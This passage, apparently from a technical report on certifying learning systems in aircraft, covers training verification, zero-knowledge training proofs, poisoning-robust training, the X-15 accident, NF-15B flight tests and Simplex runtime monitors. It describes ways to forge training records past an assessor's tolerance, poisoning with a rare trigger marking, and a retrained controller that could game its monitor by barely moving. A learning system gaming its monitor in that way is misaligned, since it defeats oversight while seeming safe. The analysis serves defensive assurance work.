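A dishonest developer can exploit that tolerance. Suppose the assessor accepts a difference of 0.01 per interval. Training on good records would give a gauge with *w* = 5, but the developer wants to pass off one with *w* = 6 as the result. The developer declares a step size so small that genuine training would hardly move *w*, then increases *w* by 0.01 at each checkpoint. After 100 intervals, *w* has gone from 5 to 6 and every comparison has passed. However, the loss on the good records rises throughout, so an assessor who looks at the training curves would have reason to be suspicious.

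An exact comparison prevents this attack but not all others. With *w* = 3, the gauge's record with signal 2 has a gradient of −16. A record with signal 4 and level 14 is wrong, because the true level at that signal is 20, but its gradient is 2 × (12 − 14) × 4, which is also −16. A developer who trained on the wrong record could list the correct record with signal 2 instead, and the assessor would reproduce the step exactly. Matching the gradients of thousands of weights at once is much harder, but a developer who can choose among many records has more chances to succeed.

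Committing to the data before training reduces this freedom, especially if someone other than the developer signs the records. A related procedure, proof-of-training-data, also tests the checkpoints for traces of the declared records. In the gauge, one step on the record with signal 2 lowers the loss on that record from 16 to 5.76. If the loss on a logged batch has not fallen by the next checkpoint, the program may never have used that batch. This test can reveal that a large part of the data is missing, but probably not that one video frame has replaced a nearly identical one.

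These procedures suit certification better than a dispute between strangers, because the authority can ask for the original files and visit the developer, and because an honest mistake is likely to affect many intervals. Deliberate forgery is a greater concern when the applicant buys training from another company and cannot observe the training.

For online learning, if the aircraft logged the starting weights and every measurement, a ground computer could replay the updates after landing. A two-hour flight with the NF-15B's controller would involve up to 576,000 updates, which should be manageable for a small network. The replay can show that the onboard computer malfunctioned, but only after the flight. Two identical flight computers could compare their weights after every update and detect a hardware fault immediately. The comparison would not reveal a program error or a faulty sensor,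 because both computers would run the same program and learn from the same sensors.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can convince an assessor that a calculation is correct without revealing the data or the weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes these numbers but keeps them secret, and then expresses every training step as equations. For the gauge, they are

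*r* = *w* × *s*

*g* = 2 × (*r* − *y*) × *s*

new *w* = *w* − 0.05 × *g*

where *y* is the label, *r* the reading and *g* the gradient. The proof shows that the committed numbers satisfy all the equations.

The assessor can check such a proof without repeating the training, because a random test can replace a long calculation. Suppose the developer claims that two polynomials of degree one million are identical. If they differ, they can agree at no more than a million points. If the assessor compares them at one point chosen at random from about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ possibilities, the chance of missing the difference is less than one in two trillion.

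The activation function ReLU does not fit easily into equations of this kind. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, developed a special proof for ReLU and its gradient. Their system also combines the proofs for different layers and training steps, and need not follow the order in which training performed them. An earlier proof of training had been practical for logistic regression, a much simpler model, but they knew of no earlier zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training that could handle networks with millions of parameters. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports that zkDL can generate a proof within tens of seconds for a network with 10 million parameters.

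If every training step had a separate proof, the evidence would grow as training went on. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains how a system called Kaizen avoids this by chaining the proofs. Each round's proof also confirms that the previous round's proof was valid, so checking the last one is enough to verify the whole run. According to *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025), Kaizen takes 15 minutes per iteration for VGG-11, an image-recognition network. The size of the proof and the time to check it do not depend on the number of iterations.

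At that rate, a run of 10,000 iterations would need about 104 days of proving. This is slow but conceivable for a network that an applicant updates once a year. Kaizen's figure is not directly comparable with zkDL's, which looks far better, because the networks differ and Kaizen's time includes chaining.

*A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) describes zero-knowledge proof systems as far from able to prove the training of the largest language models efficiently. Aviation may not need models that large. The networks that Collins Aerospace supplied to the verification competition have at most 262,000 parameters.

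These proofs check equations exactly, so a forger has no error tolerance to exploit. However, the training has to use arithmetic that the equations can represent, typically with whole numbers instead of the usual 32-bit floating-point format. The proof also shows only that the training followed the equations, so it would not reveal a mistake in the equations themselves, such as one that halves the gradient at every step.

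Secrecy matters less in certification than in the commercial settings that researchers designed these systems for. An authority can normally inspect an applicant's data in confidence, and it would still need to know whether the labels are right. The proofs could help an aircraft manufacturer that buys a network from a supplier who will not disclose the training data. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* also describes ZKAUDIT, a system that can prove properties of the hidden data as well as the training. With it, the supplier could show, for example, that every label lies in the permitted range.

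Kaizen takes 72,000 times the NF-15B's update interval to prove one training iteration of VGG-11. The NF-15B controller's network is far smaller and would need less time, but the flight computer would have to produce the proof while also flying the aircraft. After landing, the operator has the complete log, and replaying it is simpler than producing a proof.

### Limiting the effect of wrong records

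The gauge whose labels were 20 per cent too high would pass all these checks, because the software is correct, the assessor can reproduce every interval, and a cryptographic proof would confirm that training on the committed records gives *w* = 6. An applicant who cannot be sure that every record is right may still be able to prove how much harm the wrong ones can do.

If every label may be slightly wrong, the gauge allows a direct calculation. Training that minimises the squared error ends at

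*w* = Σ(*s* × *y*) / Σ*s*²

where the sums run over all the records. If no label is off by more than 0.2, *w* can be off by at most 0.2 × Σ*s*/Σ*s*². With every signal at 10, that is 0.02. With every signal at 1, it is 0.2, because the same absolute error is a much larger share of a low level. This bound covers an instrument that errs in the same direction every time, as long as someone has checked that it stays within 0.2.

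A few records may instead be completely wrong. A single label of one million would ruin the gauge under this formula, so the applicant has to change the training method.

A developer can limit the effect of bad training records by dividing the data into, say, 51 separate groups and training one network on each. All 51 networks then classify each image, and the most common answer wins. A bad record can affect only the network trained on its group. Suppose 40 networks output "runway" and 11 output "no runway". If bad records had corrupted 14 of the 40, the correct vote could have been as close as 26 to 25, still in favor of "runway". With 15 corrupted, the result could have been different. The vote therefore certifies that 14 or fewer bad records could not have changed the answer.

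Because a certified answer can still be wrong, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the answer is both correct and certified. If the vote is right on 930 of 1,000 images, but has a large enough lead on only 610 of those 930, the certified accuracy at 14 bad records is 61 per cent.

Splitting the data can leave most of the networks with no examples of a rare condition. In the earlier example of 10,000 approaches with ten in fog, at least 41 of the 51 networks would never have trained on a foggy image. They might easily outvote the others, and the certificate would then apply to a wrong answer.

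How the developer groups the records also determines which faults the certificate covers. One faulty camera can produce hundreds of bad records, and if the developer distributes them at random, they can reach all 51 groups. Keeping all the records from each camera in one group limits the fault to one network. The certificate then tolerates 14 faulty cameras, however many images each has taken, but each network learns from less varied data.

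The same approach could work on board for a simple function. An aircraft could carry five copies of the fuel gauge's parameter, each learned from a different airport's fuel trucks, and use the middle value. If the five values are 4.97, 4.99, 5.00, 5.02 and 5.04, corrupting any one of them leaves the middle value between 4.99 and 5.02. A flight controller cannot split its data by source, because all its records come from the same few sensors.

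### Carrying intervals through the training

Abstract gradient training bounds the damage that bad records can do to a single network. It replaces each weight with an interval that contains every value the weight could have reached, whatever the bad records were. The training must limit each gradient value to a set range (clipping), because otherwise one bad record could cause an arbitrarily large step.

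Suppose one of ten training records may be completely wrong. The program clips each record's gradient to between −1 and 1, averages the ten, and multiplies the result by a step size of 0.1 to update a parameter. The bad record can change its own clipped gradient by at most 2, which changes the average by at most 0.2 and the parameter by at most 0.02.

After the first step, the parameter is no longer a single number. The next gradients depend on it, so the program has to calculate an interval for each of them as well. Suppose the gauge starts at *w* = 4.5, all ten signals are 1 and the nine good labels are 5. With half the squared error as the loss, each good record has a gradient of *w* − 5. The intervals then develop as follows:

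| Steps | Interval the method calculates for *w* | Values that training could really reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.535 to 4.555 | 4.535 to 4.555 |
| 2 | 4.565 to 4.607 | 4.567 to 4.605 |
| 10 | 4.65 to 4.96 | 4.74 to 4.87 |
| 20 | 4.41 to 5.44 | 4.83 to 5.02 |

If the gauge works for any *w* between 4.5 and 5.5, the method certifies the result after 10 steps but not after 20. In the real training, a low *w* increases more than a high one, so the gap between them shrinks. Simple interval arithmetic loses this connection and combines the lowest *w* with the small increase that belongs to the highest, so its error grows at every step.

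Larger batches make the intervals much tighter. With one bad record in a batch of 1,000 instead of a batch of ten, the first step can shift the parameter by only 0.0002. Methods that track how the weight and the gradient depend on each other give tighter intervals but need more computation. The developer can also train for fewer steps, starting from weights whose origin is not in doubt.

The applicant must state how many bad records the certificate should tolerate, and can base that number on evidence about labelling. In the earlier example of two independent annotators, an average of about 12 labels out of 30,000 would be wrong. The probability of 18 or fewer wrong labels is about 96 per cent, so an applicant might ask for a certificate that tolerates 18. Such a certificate would also be relevant to Objective LM-11, which calls for an analysis of the learning algorithm's stability, because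 EASA's guidance lists replaced records and labelling errors among the possible causes of instability.

This method is more realistic on board than a cryptographic proof, because the computer only has to track an upper and a lower limit for each weight as well as the weight itself. But a controller that learns from one measurement at a time has no other records to reduce the effect of a bad one. With the same clipping and step size, a single measurement can shift the parameter by 0.2. Clipping also slows learning when large gradients are genuine. In the example, *w* can move by at most 0.1 per step, so a change from 3 to 5 takes at least 20 steps. At the NF-15B's rate that is a quarter of a second, which may be acceptable, but the change would take longer with a smaller, safer step size.

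The calculation assumes that the nine good records stay the same whatever the tenth contains. In flight, a bad measurement alters later ones because the controller's commands affect its own training data. The certificate for the parameter would therefore be valid only if the analysis also included the aircraft's motion.

### Checking only the finished model

A manufacturer might reasonably argue that this proof is unnecessary, because the aircraft carries only the finished weights, and a good network is equally safe however well its training was documented or carried out. Even faulty software can produce the right parameter, as in the gauge example with the halved gradient. The applicant would then put its effort into testing the deployed model, which is also where the FAA wants more attention. LM-03 allows for this approach, since an applicant who seeks no credit from the training environment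 has little to qualify.

This argument depends on how completely the applicant can check the model. Suppose a network fails on one input in a million. A test with 30,000 independent inputs has only a 3 per cent chance of including such a failure. If a fleet of aircraft processes a billion images a day, the network will fail about 1,000 times a day. Someone who poisons the training data can make the failure rarer still, for example by tying it to one unusual marking beside a runway, and the test set will probably contain no image of that marking.

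EASA regards a model's behaviour as inseparable from its data and training, and asks for evidence about both in addition to tests of the finished model. This evidence has limits. A training run can be reproducible and still contain a mistake, and a certificate that covers up to 18 bad records gives no guarantee if there are 500.

The value of training evidence depends on the network. If a network has a few measured inputs and the applicant can prove that it meets its requirements over the whole operational design domain, how it was trained matters very little. No such proof is available for a camera network, and evidence that the training run used only the audited images can rule out some failures that tests would miss.

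A network that learns in flight has no finished model to check. If the applicant has proved that every weight setting within the permitted limits is safe, the applicant needs a correct program to enforce those limits, but not an accurate record of the learning. If the limits are too wide for such a proof, safety depends on the update rule and the data that arrive. The most useful evidence would then be a machine-checked proof that the update program is correct, including its rounding, and a bound on how far a stated number of bad measurements could move the weights and the aircraft.

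## Simulation and flight tests, and monitors that limit the learning system

A proof about an update program holds only for the equations its designers chose, so they need to test whether those equations describe a real aircraft. The worst test result so far came in 1967, when an adaptive controller contributed to the loss of an X-15, a rocket plane that flew to the edge of space. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace flight accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

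### The loss of the X-15-3

Of the three X-15s, only the third carried the MH-96, an adaptive controller made by Honeywell. It had no neural network. In each of the pitch, roll and yaw axes, it multiplied the difference between the desired and measured rates of rotation by a gain, and it kept adjusting that gain during the flight. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct how it did this. A filter picked out oscillations in the control signal at around 0.5 cycles per second, where the designers expected instability to appear. The gain computer then calculated

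*y* = size of the filtered oscillation − a fixed threshold

It lowered the gain when *y* was positive and raised it when *y* was negative, which kept the gain about as high as it could be without making the aircraft oscillate. Pilots generally rated this aircraft at least as highly as the two with fixed-gain systems, and the advantage was clearest during re-entry, when flight conditions changed fastest.

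*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives a timeline of the accident. A minute after launch, arcing in an experiment on the right wingtip disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Management had not required environmental tests of the equipment because it did not count as critical to flight. The pilot, Michael Adams, reported warning lights and then the loss of his pitch and roll dampers. The nose drifted to the right, and the aircraft entered a spin. It came out after three revolutions, upside down in a 45-degree dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to oscillate and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that.

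The adaptive controller therefore did not start the accident, but Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from its oscillation destroyed the aircraft. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate when its gain was at or near the maximum. Adams was supposed to disengage it when he switched to manual control, but the evidence indicates that he forgot. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. The design relied on an overloaded pilot with unreliable instruments to recognise that the controller had become dangerous and turn it off.

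Dydek and colleagues tested a possible explanation in simulation. They modelled the electrical fault as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path and went into a spin, and the adaptive gains began to oscillate. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing rocking before the drift or the recovery from the spin.

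The team then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that has a stability proof. The new controller adds learned corrections to a conventional controller, which the team designed for ten points along the planned flight. It keeps the learned parameters within a bound. It also subtracts the part of the error caused by a control surface reaching its limit, so it does not learn from errors it cannot correct. The simulated aircraft completed its flight with the same fault, which cut the right-hand surface's effective travel from 30 degrees each way to 6.

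The simulation does not support Dydek and colleagues' conclusion that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. The 80 per cent loss is an assumption about what the electrical fault did, and the new controller's theory explicitly allows for this kind of loss, so the test suited the design. The simulation also replaced the pilot with an automatic program. Barshi and colleagues say a proximate cause was that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted Adams to possible control problems and false data. They also list several contributing factors, including an attitude display with two modes. Adams's control inputs suggest that he read the display as if it were in the other mode. A simulation without a pilot could not show whether the aircraft would have survived that mistake with a better controller.

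### Simulators before flight

By the time of the F-15 project, NASA's engineers tested learning controllers on a series of increasingly realistic simulators. In the sequence Jacklin and colleagues describe, the first simulator runs linear equations on a desktop computer. Later ones add nonlinear effects, a cockpit, the actual flight computer and finally the aircraft itself, parked and connected to the simulation. The linear equations leave out important failures, such as a stuck rudder, which adds a constant push that a linear model cannot represent.

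Even a realistic simulation may not cover enough cases. Jacklin and colleagues describe a NASA tool that can run a simulation with every combination of its input values. With ten values for each of eight quantities, that would be 100 million runs, or more than three years at one second per run. Another tool, RASCLE, starts from one case and moves in the direction that reduces stability fastest, so it can find a failure in far fewer runs. But it could miss a separate region of instability, much as a network's training can stop at a local minimum. Jacklin and colleagues acknowledge that simulated cases can reveal problems but cannot guarantee their absence.

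### The F-15 flights

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project began with networks that engineers had trained on the ground, and later flew networks that learned in the air. In 2006, its pilots flew the NF-15B with a controller whose network directly changes the flight commands. In the design that Gupta, Guenther and colleagues describe, a conventional program uses a model of the intact aircraft to calculate how far each control surface must move to produce the desired rotation. If damage makes that model wrong, the network learns a correction that the controller adds to its command. The network passes its inputs through fixed functions, multiplies the results together and outputs a weighted sum of the products, learning only the weights.

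To limit this learning, the engineers put dead zones on the inputs to the weight update and limits on the weights themselves, according to slides by Bosworth. The update law also contains a leak that pulls the weights back. The leak is proportional to the error, so the weights should not fade much in quiet flight, whereas with a constant leak they would.

The flights used two simulated failures. In the first, the flight computers held a stabilator at a fixed angle. In the second, the engineers made the aircraft less stable by changing how strongly the canards, small control surfaces in front of the wings, responded to the angle of attack. The flight computers normally move the canards in this way because this F-15 is unstable with them fixed. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* compares flights with and without adaptation after the canard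 failure. Adaptation improved the stability margins, but continued manoeuvring kept changing the weights. That would complicate certification, because a margin measured after one manoeuvre might not hold after the next.

In the stabilator tests, as described at the start, pitch response improved but the aircraft tended to oscillate in roll. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes classify the roll problem as a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections arrive late and reinforce the motion they are meant to stop. This is a serious difficulty for simulation because pilots also learn. While the network changed the aircraft's response, the pilots were changing how they moved the stick, which a fixed mathematical model of a pilot would not do.

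### Measuring how well the aircraft handles

Test pilots usually judge such effects with the Cooper–Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). The ratings are subjective, so engineers also use numerical criteria based on a simple model of the aircraft's pitch response. Gupta and colleagues fitted such a model to a simulated F-15 before damage, and again after damage with a fully trained network.

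| Quantity | Intact aircraft | Damaged aircraft, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Natural frequency (how quickly the aircraft responds) | 2.9 rad/s | 2.02 rad/s |
| Damping ratio (lower values give more overshoot) | 1.1 | 0.63 |
| Time delay | 0.005 s | 0.026 s |

Gupta and colleagues do not consider the added delay large, but the simple model fitted the damaged aircraft less well than the intact one. The numerical criteria depend on such a model describing the aircraft, so they are less reliable for damaged aircraft, which adaptation is intended to help.

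The simulations also show that the benefit of learning depended on the failure. The team tried canard gains from −0.5 to 2. At the negative end, the network clearly reduced the overshoot in pitch rate just after the failure, but it made essentially no difference at the positive end, where the disturbance was smaller. It did not noticeably change how the aircraft responded to the pilot afterwards in either case.

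The flight tests are stronger evidence than these simulations because they involved real air, sensors and pilots. But software produced the failures in otherwise intact aircraft, and the pilots expected trouble. There were also far too few flights to establish a low failure rate. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for updates, even 30 independent successes would show only that failures occur in at most about 10 per cent of such trials.

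### Simpler controllers on the F/A-18

NASA later used a modified F/A-18 to study whether a learning controller needs to be complicated. The simplest of the three it tested had one adapting parameter for pitch and one for roll. The second had a more elaborate update rule, and the third had that rule plus an extra parameter for each axis. Two pilots compared all three with a controller that did not adapt.

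The research computers on this aircraft contained a copy of the standard F/A-18 control program. Engineers flew the copy and the standard flight computer one after the other to make sure the research equipment had not changed the handling. Without that check, they could have mistaken the equipment's effects, good or bad, for those of an adaptive controller.

The F/A-18 could simulate five combinations of control-surface failures and four levels of wing damage. Its engineers chose failures that were challenging but still controllable. The tests could therefore show whether adaptation made a difficult aircraft easier to fly, but not whether it would save an aircraft that a pilot would otherwise lose.

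A simpler controller is easier to certify even if it performs no better. A reviewer can follow the stability proof for one parameter, plot that parameter for the whole flight and test both ends of its range. With dozens of weights, several different settings may produce the same response, so the reviewer learns much less from a graph of the weights.

### A measure of the network's confidence

Pilots and inspectors cannot tell from a network's weights whether it has learned enough. Gupta and colleagues describe a monitor, the confidence tool, that continuously estimates how uncertain the network's output is. The tool uses Bayesian statistics, in which each weight has a range of plausible values instead of a single one. Data make some values more probable and others less, and the updated probabilities are called the posterior distribution.

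The uncertainty in the weights then carries over to the output. For a network that adds up fixed functions *φ* with learned weights, the standard formula is

variance of the output = *φ*ᵀ**Σ***φ* + *σ*²

where the matrix **Σ** describes how uncertain the weights are and *σ*² is the variance of the measurement noise. Suppose the fuel gauge has learned *w* from 100 records at a signal of 1, with random label errors of about 0.2. The uncertainty in *w* is then 0.2/√100, or 0.02. Twice that gives a 95 per cent interval, so uncertainty in the weight contributes ±0.04 to a reading at a signal of 1. At a signal of 10, it contributes ±0.4, so the interval correctly warns that the gauge is extrapolating.

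After a failure, the calculation must also detect that old data no longer apply. If *σ* stays fixed, every new record makes **Σ** smaller, even when it contradicts all the earlier records. A useful monitor must therefore re-estimate the noise from recent errors or give old records less weight. In the gauge example, if errors on the last 100 records are about 1.0 instead of 0.2, an updated noise estimate widens the interval at a signal of 10 from ±0.4 to ±2.

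Gupta and colleagues tested their tool in a simulated flight at 20,000 feet and 0.75 times the speed of sound. The interval was narrow at first, but widened substantially when a canard failed while the pilot was pushing the stick back and forth. During later stick movements, the network continued to adapt, but the interval was much narrower. They interpret this as a sign that the network was learning to cope with the failure.

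This behaviour is desirable, but it was observed in a single simulated failure, and the paper does not propose an interval width at which the controller should disengage. A width would be difficult to choose because confidence is lowest just after a failure. A monitor that turned off the network whenever confidence dropped might do so when the aircraft most needed it. If the monitor waited to see whether confidence recovered, a bad correction could act for longer.

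A narrow interval can also be wrong. With the miscalibrated labels from the earlier example, more records only narrow the gauge's interval around the wrong *w*. In flight, the network's interval might likewise be narrow for a correction that tracks the measured response well but causes pilot-induced oscillation. The confidence measure is therefore useful as a warning, but it cannot show that the aircraft is safe.

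### Handing control to a simpler controller

A monitor can also check the aircraft's state instead of the network's confidence. Jacklin and colleagues note that in nearly all designs, a non-adaptive program already supervises the adaptive one. If that program can take control in time, safety no longer depends on what the network has learned.

In the Simplex arrangement, a high-performance learning controller normally operates the system. A runtime monitor checks for unsafe behaviour and, if necessary, switches to a simple controller that engineers have verified. A related method, shielding, replaces only the unsafe command and leaves the learning controller in charge. Simplex is a form of runtime assurance, which ASTM International describes for aviation in its standard F3269, first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation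 Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still uses Simplex as the last layer of protection in its proposal for vehicles and robots that contain large AI models.

The monitor has to act before the system leaves the recoverable set, which contains all the states from which the simple controller can still bring it back to safety. The one-variable aircraft from the stability proofs shows how to calculate this set. With *a* = 1, the aircraft follows

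*x*′ = *x* + *u*

Suppose the control surfaces limit *u* to between −3 and 3, and the fallback controller applies *u* = −3*x* up to those limits. If *x* is 2.9, the strongest correction gives *x*′ = −0.1, so the aircraft slowly recovers. If *x* is 3.1, *x* keeps growing even with the strongest correction. The recoverable set is therefore every *x* between −3 and 3.

The monitor must switch to the fallback before *x* reaches 3. Suppose the fallback takes effect 0.1 seconds after *x* crosses the monitor's threshold. In the worst case, the learning controller pushes the wrong way with full force during that time, so *x*′ = *x* + 3. Starting from 2.42, *x* then reaches 2.99, which is just inside the set. If the sensor may also be off by 0.1, the monitor has to switch when the reading reaches 2.32.

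This calculation never mentions the network's weights. It covers every command that the learning controller could send, whether the network is well trained, poisoned or broken. To rely on it, the applicant has to show that:

- the fallback brings the system back from every state in the recoverable set;
- the monitor switches early enough, allowing for delays and sensor errors;
- the switch works and does not cause a dangerous jolt;
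- a fault in the learning software cannot disable the monitor or the fallback.

To show safety, the applicant no longer has to prove that learning converges, that the training data are correct or that the weights stay in a certain range. These properties still matter for performance, because if the network learns badly, the monitor will keep switching to the fallback and the operator will rarely use the adaptive controller it paid for.

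A Simplex design makes formal verification much easier. The fallback and the monitor can be small, fixed programs, so engineers can prove their properties once and the proofs remain valid after every update to the network. In *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software*, Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues (2007) considered formal verification of adaptive systems unattractive because an accurate formal model of the system and its surroundings is hard to build. They recommended evidence about the product's behaviour, together with safety monitors. A Simplex design follows that advice, although the proofs still need a reliable model of the aircraft.

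### When the aircraft itself has changed

That dependence on a model matters most after damage. Suppose a failure leaves the one-variable aircraft with 20 per cent of its control effectiveness, as in the X-15 simulation, so that it follows *x*′ = *x* + 0.2*u*. The strongest possible correction is now 0.6, so the recoverable set shrinks to between −0.6 and 0.6. A monitor still set to switch at a reading of 2.32 would switch far too late. The fallback *u* = −3*x* would also fail to stabilise the aircraft, because it now gives *x*′ = 0.4*x*.

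Engineers who foresee this failure could choose a fallback with a gain of 10, which would stabilise both the intact and the damaged aircraft in this model. To leave enough margin after damage, the monitor would have to switch to the fallback at about 0.38 instead of 2.32. Because the monitor cannot detect damage, it would have to use the lower threshold on every flight, and would interrupt many manoeuvres that are safe for an intact aircraft. A high gain also makes oscillation more likely when the actuators respond slowly.

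The argument for using a conventional controller as the fallback is circular when nobody foresaw the damage, because designers add a learning controller precisely because the conventional one may fail on a damaged aircraft. Alexander and colleagues address part of this problem by arguing that an adaptive controller is at least as safe as a conventional one if it behaves the same wherever the conventional one is safe, and is also safe in some situations where the conventional one is not. The applicant must also show that the functions intended for damage cannot make an intact aircraft more dangerous.

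Alexander and colleagues suggest testing both controllers side by side in the situations the conventional one can handle. A monitor can support this part of the argument, for example by preventing the network from taking over while the conventional controller works. For other situations, the applicant has to simulate possible kinds of damage and show that the adaptive controller does better. This seems more realistic than requiring guaranteed recovery, which no fallback can provide for arbitrary damage. But the monitor must recognise the damage correctly. If it misclassifies a sensor failure as a jammed stabilator, it could give the network control of an aircraft that was flying normally.

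### Retraining after an intervention

In the original Simplex design, the fallback stays in control once it has taken over. The Neural Simplex Architecture, which Phan and colleagues proposed in 2020, can return control to the neural controller and retrains that controller online after it outputs an unsafe action. The case studies include an artificial pancreas and a ground rover moving among obstacles.

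The safety argument does not change during this retraining, because the monitor treats each new version as untrusted. This makes the design one of the clearest ways to certify online learning, provided the system has a suitable fallback. The retraining may still go wrong. For example, a controller could learn to avoid interventions by hardly moving. The monitor would allow this because the system remains safe, so the applicant would need separate tests to show that the controller still performs its task.

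### Aircraft taxiing by camera

Perception is harder to monitor than control, because the system must determine its position before it can detect danger. In 2020, Cofer and colleagues at Collins Aerospace demonstrated a runtime assurance design based on ASTM F3269 for a neural network that guides a taxiing aircraft. They combined several kinds of monitor with critical components generated by formal methods. The system remained safe even when the network had defects.

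Taxiing suits this approach unusually well because the aircraft moves slowly and can brake to a stop in most situations. The recoverable set depends mainly on speed, braking distance and distance from the edge of the taxiway. An aircraft moving at 10 metres per second and decelerating at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If the monitor and brakes take one second to respond, it needs another 10 metres.

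The monitor needs a source for the aircraft's position other than the camera network, and that source must not fail for the same reason. If the controller and the monitor both use the network's output, and the network gives a position on the centre line when the aircraft is close to the edge, neither will detect the error. A second camera network trained on the same images might misread the same shadow.

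### Monitored learning in image recognition

Many image-recognition tasks have no second source for the correct answer. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, tried to monitor continued learning for such tasks. Their employer, a US Navy research centre, wants a vision system that tracks activity on the decks of aircraft carriers and amphibious assault ships, but the experiments used the much simpler task of recognising handwritten digits that gradually rotate.

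Several small networks classify each image, and another network, the manager, weighs their answers using trust scores. One score measures how different the image is from the training data, and others measure how decisively the network chose its answer. Each classifier has a reserved set of weights and an active set that can change. The active weights replace the reserved ones only under the following conditions:

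1. A human supervisor approves, unless the operator has turned off this requirement.
2. The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
3. The old weights fail those standards, or perform worse than the new ones when the operator has chosen to maximise performance.

A monitor also tests the system on a stored set of images to detect forgetting. It can alert the user, start retraining or shut down the system. The design lies between online learning and retrained updates, because the weights change in service but the system checks new weights before relying on them.

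A network trained on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees clearly needed to adapt to larger rotations. It recognised all the test digits rotated by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22 per cent of those rotated by 90 to 120 degrees. However, when the digits rotated by 10 degrees at each step, retraining made no significant difference. In another set of trials, which Goodman and colleagues describe as having slowly changing data, retraining kept accuracy higher and extended the range of rotations the system could handle. The monitor raised an alarm at 50 to 60 degrees for the versions that did not retrain or that replaced their data slowly.

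These results support monitored retraining when conditions change gradually, but they are preliminary. Goodman and colleagues averaged only three runs of each trial. The slow trials also used steps of 5 to 20 degrees, while the fast ones used 10-degree steps, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from speed. The experiments did not test the framework's component meant to certify that the system will meet its requirements for a certain time.

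The monitor's main weakness is that it cannot measure accuracy on incoming images, because they are unlabelled. It relies instead on the trust scores, which correlated with accuracy in these experiments. The confidence that Goodman and colleagues report is the highest trust score from any one network, so a single overconfident network could hide low scores from the others. The system also adds confidently classified images to its own training data. If the digits kept rotating to 180 degrees, a 6 would look like a 9, and the system could confidently classify it as a 9 and train on that wrong label.

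### Where the argument works

Runtime assurance requires a safe fallback, a trustworthy measurement and a recoverable set. The table gives a judgement of how well some typical tasks meet these conditions.

| Task | Safe fallback | Independent measurement | Recoverable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling an intact aircraft | Conventional controller | Motion sensors | Engineers can calculate it from known equations |
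| Controlling a damaged aircraft | Conventional controller, if it still works | Motion sensors, if they still work | Depends on the damage |
| Taxiing by camera | Braking | Satellite or inertial position | Follows from speed and braking distance |
| Detecting a runway during landing | Climbing away for another attempt | Radio guidance or satellite position, where available | Lasts until the aircraft is too low or too slow to climb away |
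| Measuring fuel | A frozen gauge | Fuel loaded minus fuel burned | Lasts while enough fuel remains to reach an airport |
| Reading medical scans | A clinician's own reading | A biopsy or later scan, often after weeks | May end before anyone discovers the mistake |

Control tasks often meet all three conditions because the danger appears in quantities that sensors can measure, such as speed or angle. Perception can meet them too, as the runway detector does, when it serves a physical task with a safe fallback. A system that reads scans lacks this protection because, if it misses a tumour, no sensor registers a dangerous state that would trigger the monitor to call in the clinician.

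Zheng and colleagues propose that perception components should report their uncertainty and output "unknown" when their assumptions fail. The components should also translate images into explicit descriptions of objects and their positions, so that engineers can verify the software that uses those descriptions. These measures would help with inputs that the network recognises as unfamiliar. But Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that errors in perception carry over into the descriptions, and their paper is a research agenda that does not show the approach works in service.

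An operator could instead keep the approved frozen model as the fallback and use its output whenever the two models disagree. This prevents the learning model from introducing new mistakes, but also from correcting those the frozen model already makes. Suppose a runway detector that has learned from winter images correctly recognises a snow-covered runway that the frozen version misses. The monitor would detect only the disagreement, so it would replace the correct answer with the wrong one.

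## Approved systems and their changes in service

The best-documented agreement on how to certify a learned airborne function covers Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function. It suggests the best cruising altitude, and it is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports a panel at which Collins engineer Kyle Ford explained that the company chose a function that offered pilots nothing new because it wanted to test the certification path itself. Doing so took more than a year of direct work with the FAA.

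### The cruise-level network

Collins began with a white paper that described the network's architecture and operational design domain, along with the data and training mentioned earlier. It also gave test results for accuracy, reliability and the criteria that apply to an advisory function. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in issue paper SP06883WI-Q. The method applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. The FAA did not relax its demands even though the network was only one component of a larger program.

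The published account lists the kinds of evidence the FAA expects, such as test results, but another manufacturer cannot learn from it how many test records were enough or how large an error the FAA tolerated. The issue paper also does not approve any equipment or record how the network performs in service.

The case was also unusually easy, because the algorithm the network replaced could compute a reference answer for any test input. According to Evans, Ford stressed that Collins trains such networks offline and freezes them, so the agreement is evidence only about frozen models. If new engines changed an aircraft's fuel consumption, Collins might have to retrain the network, and the ordinary rules for design changes would apply.

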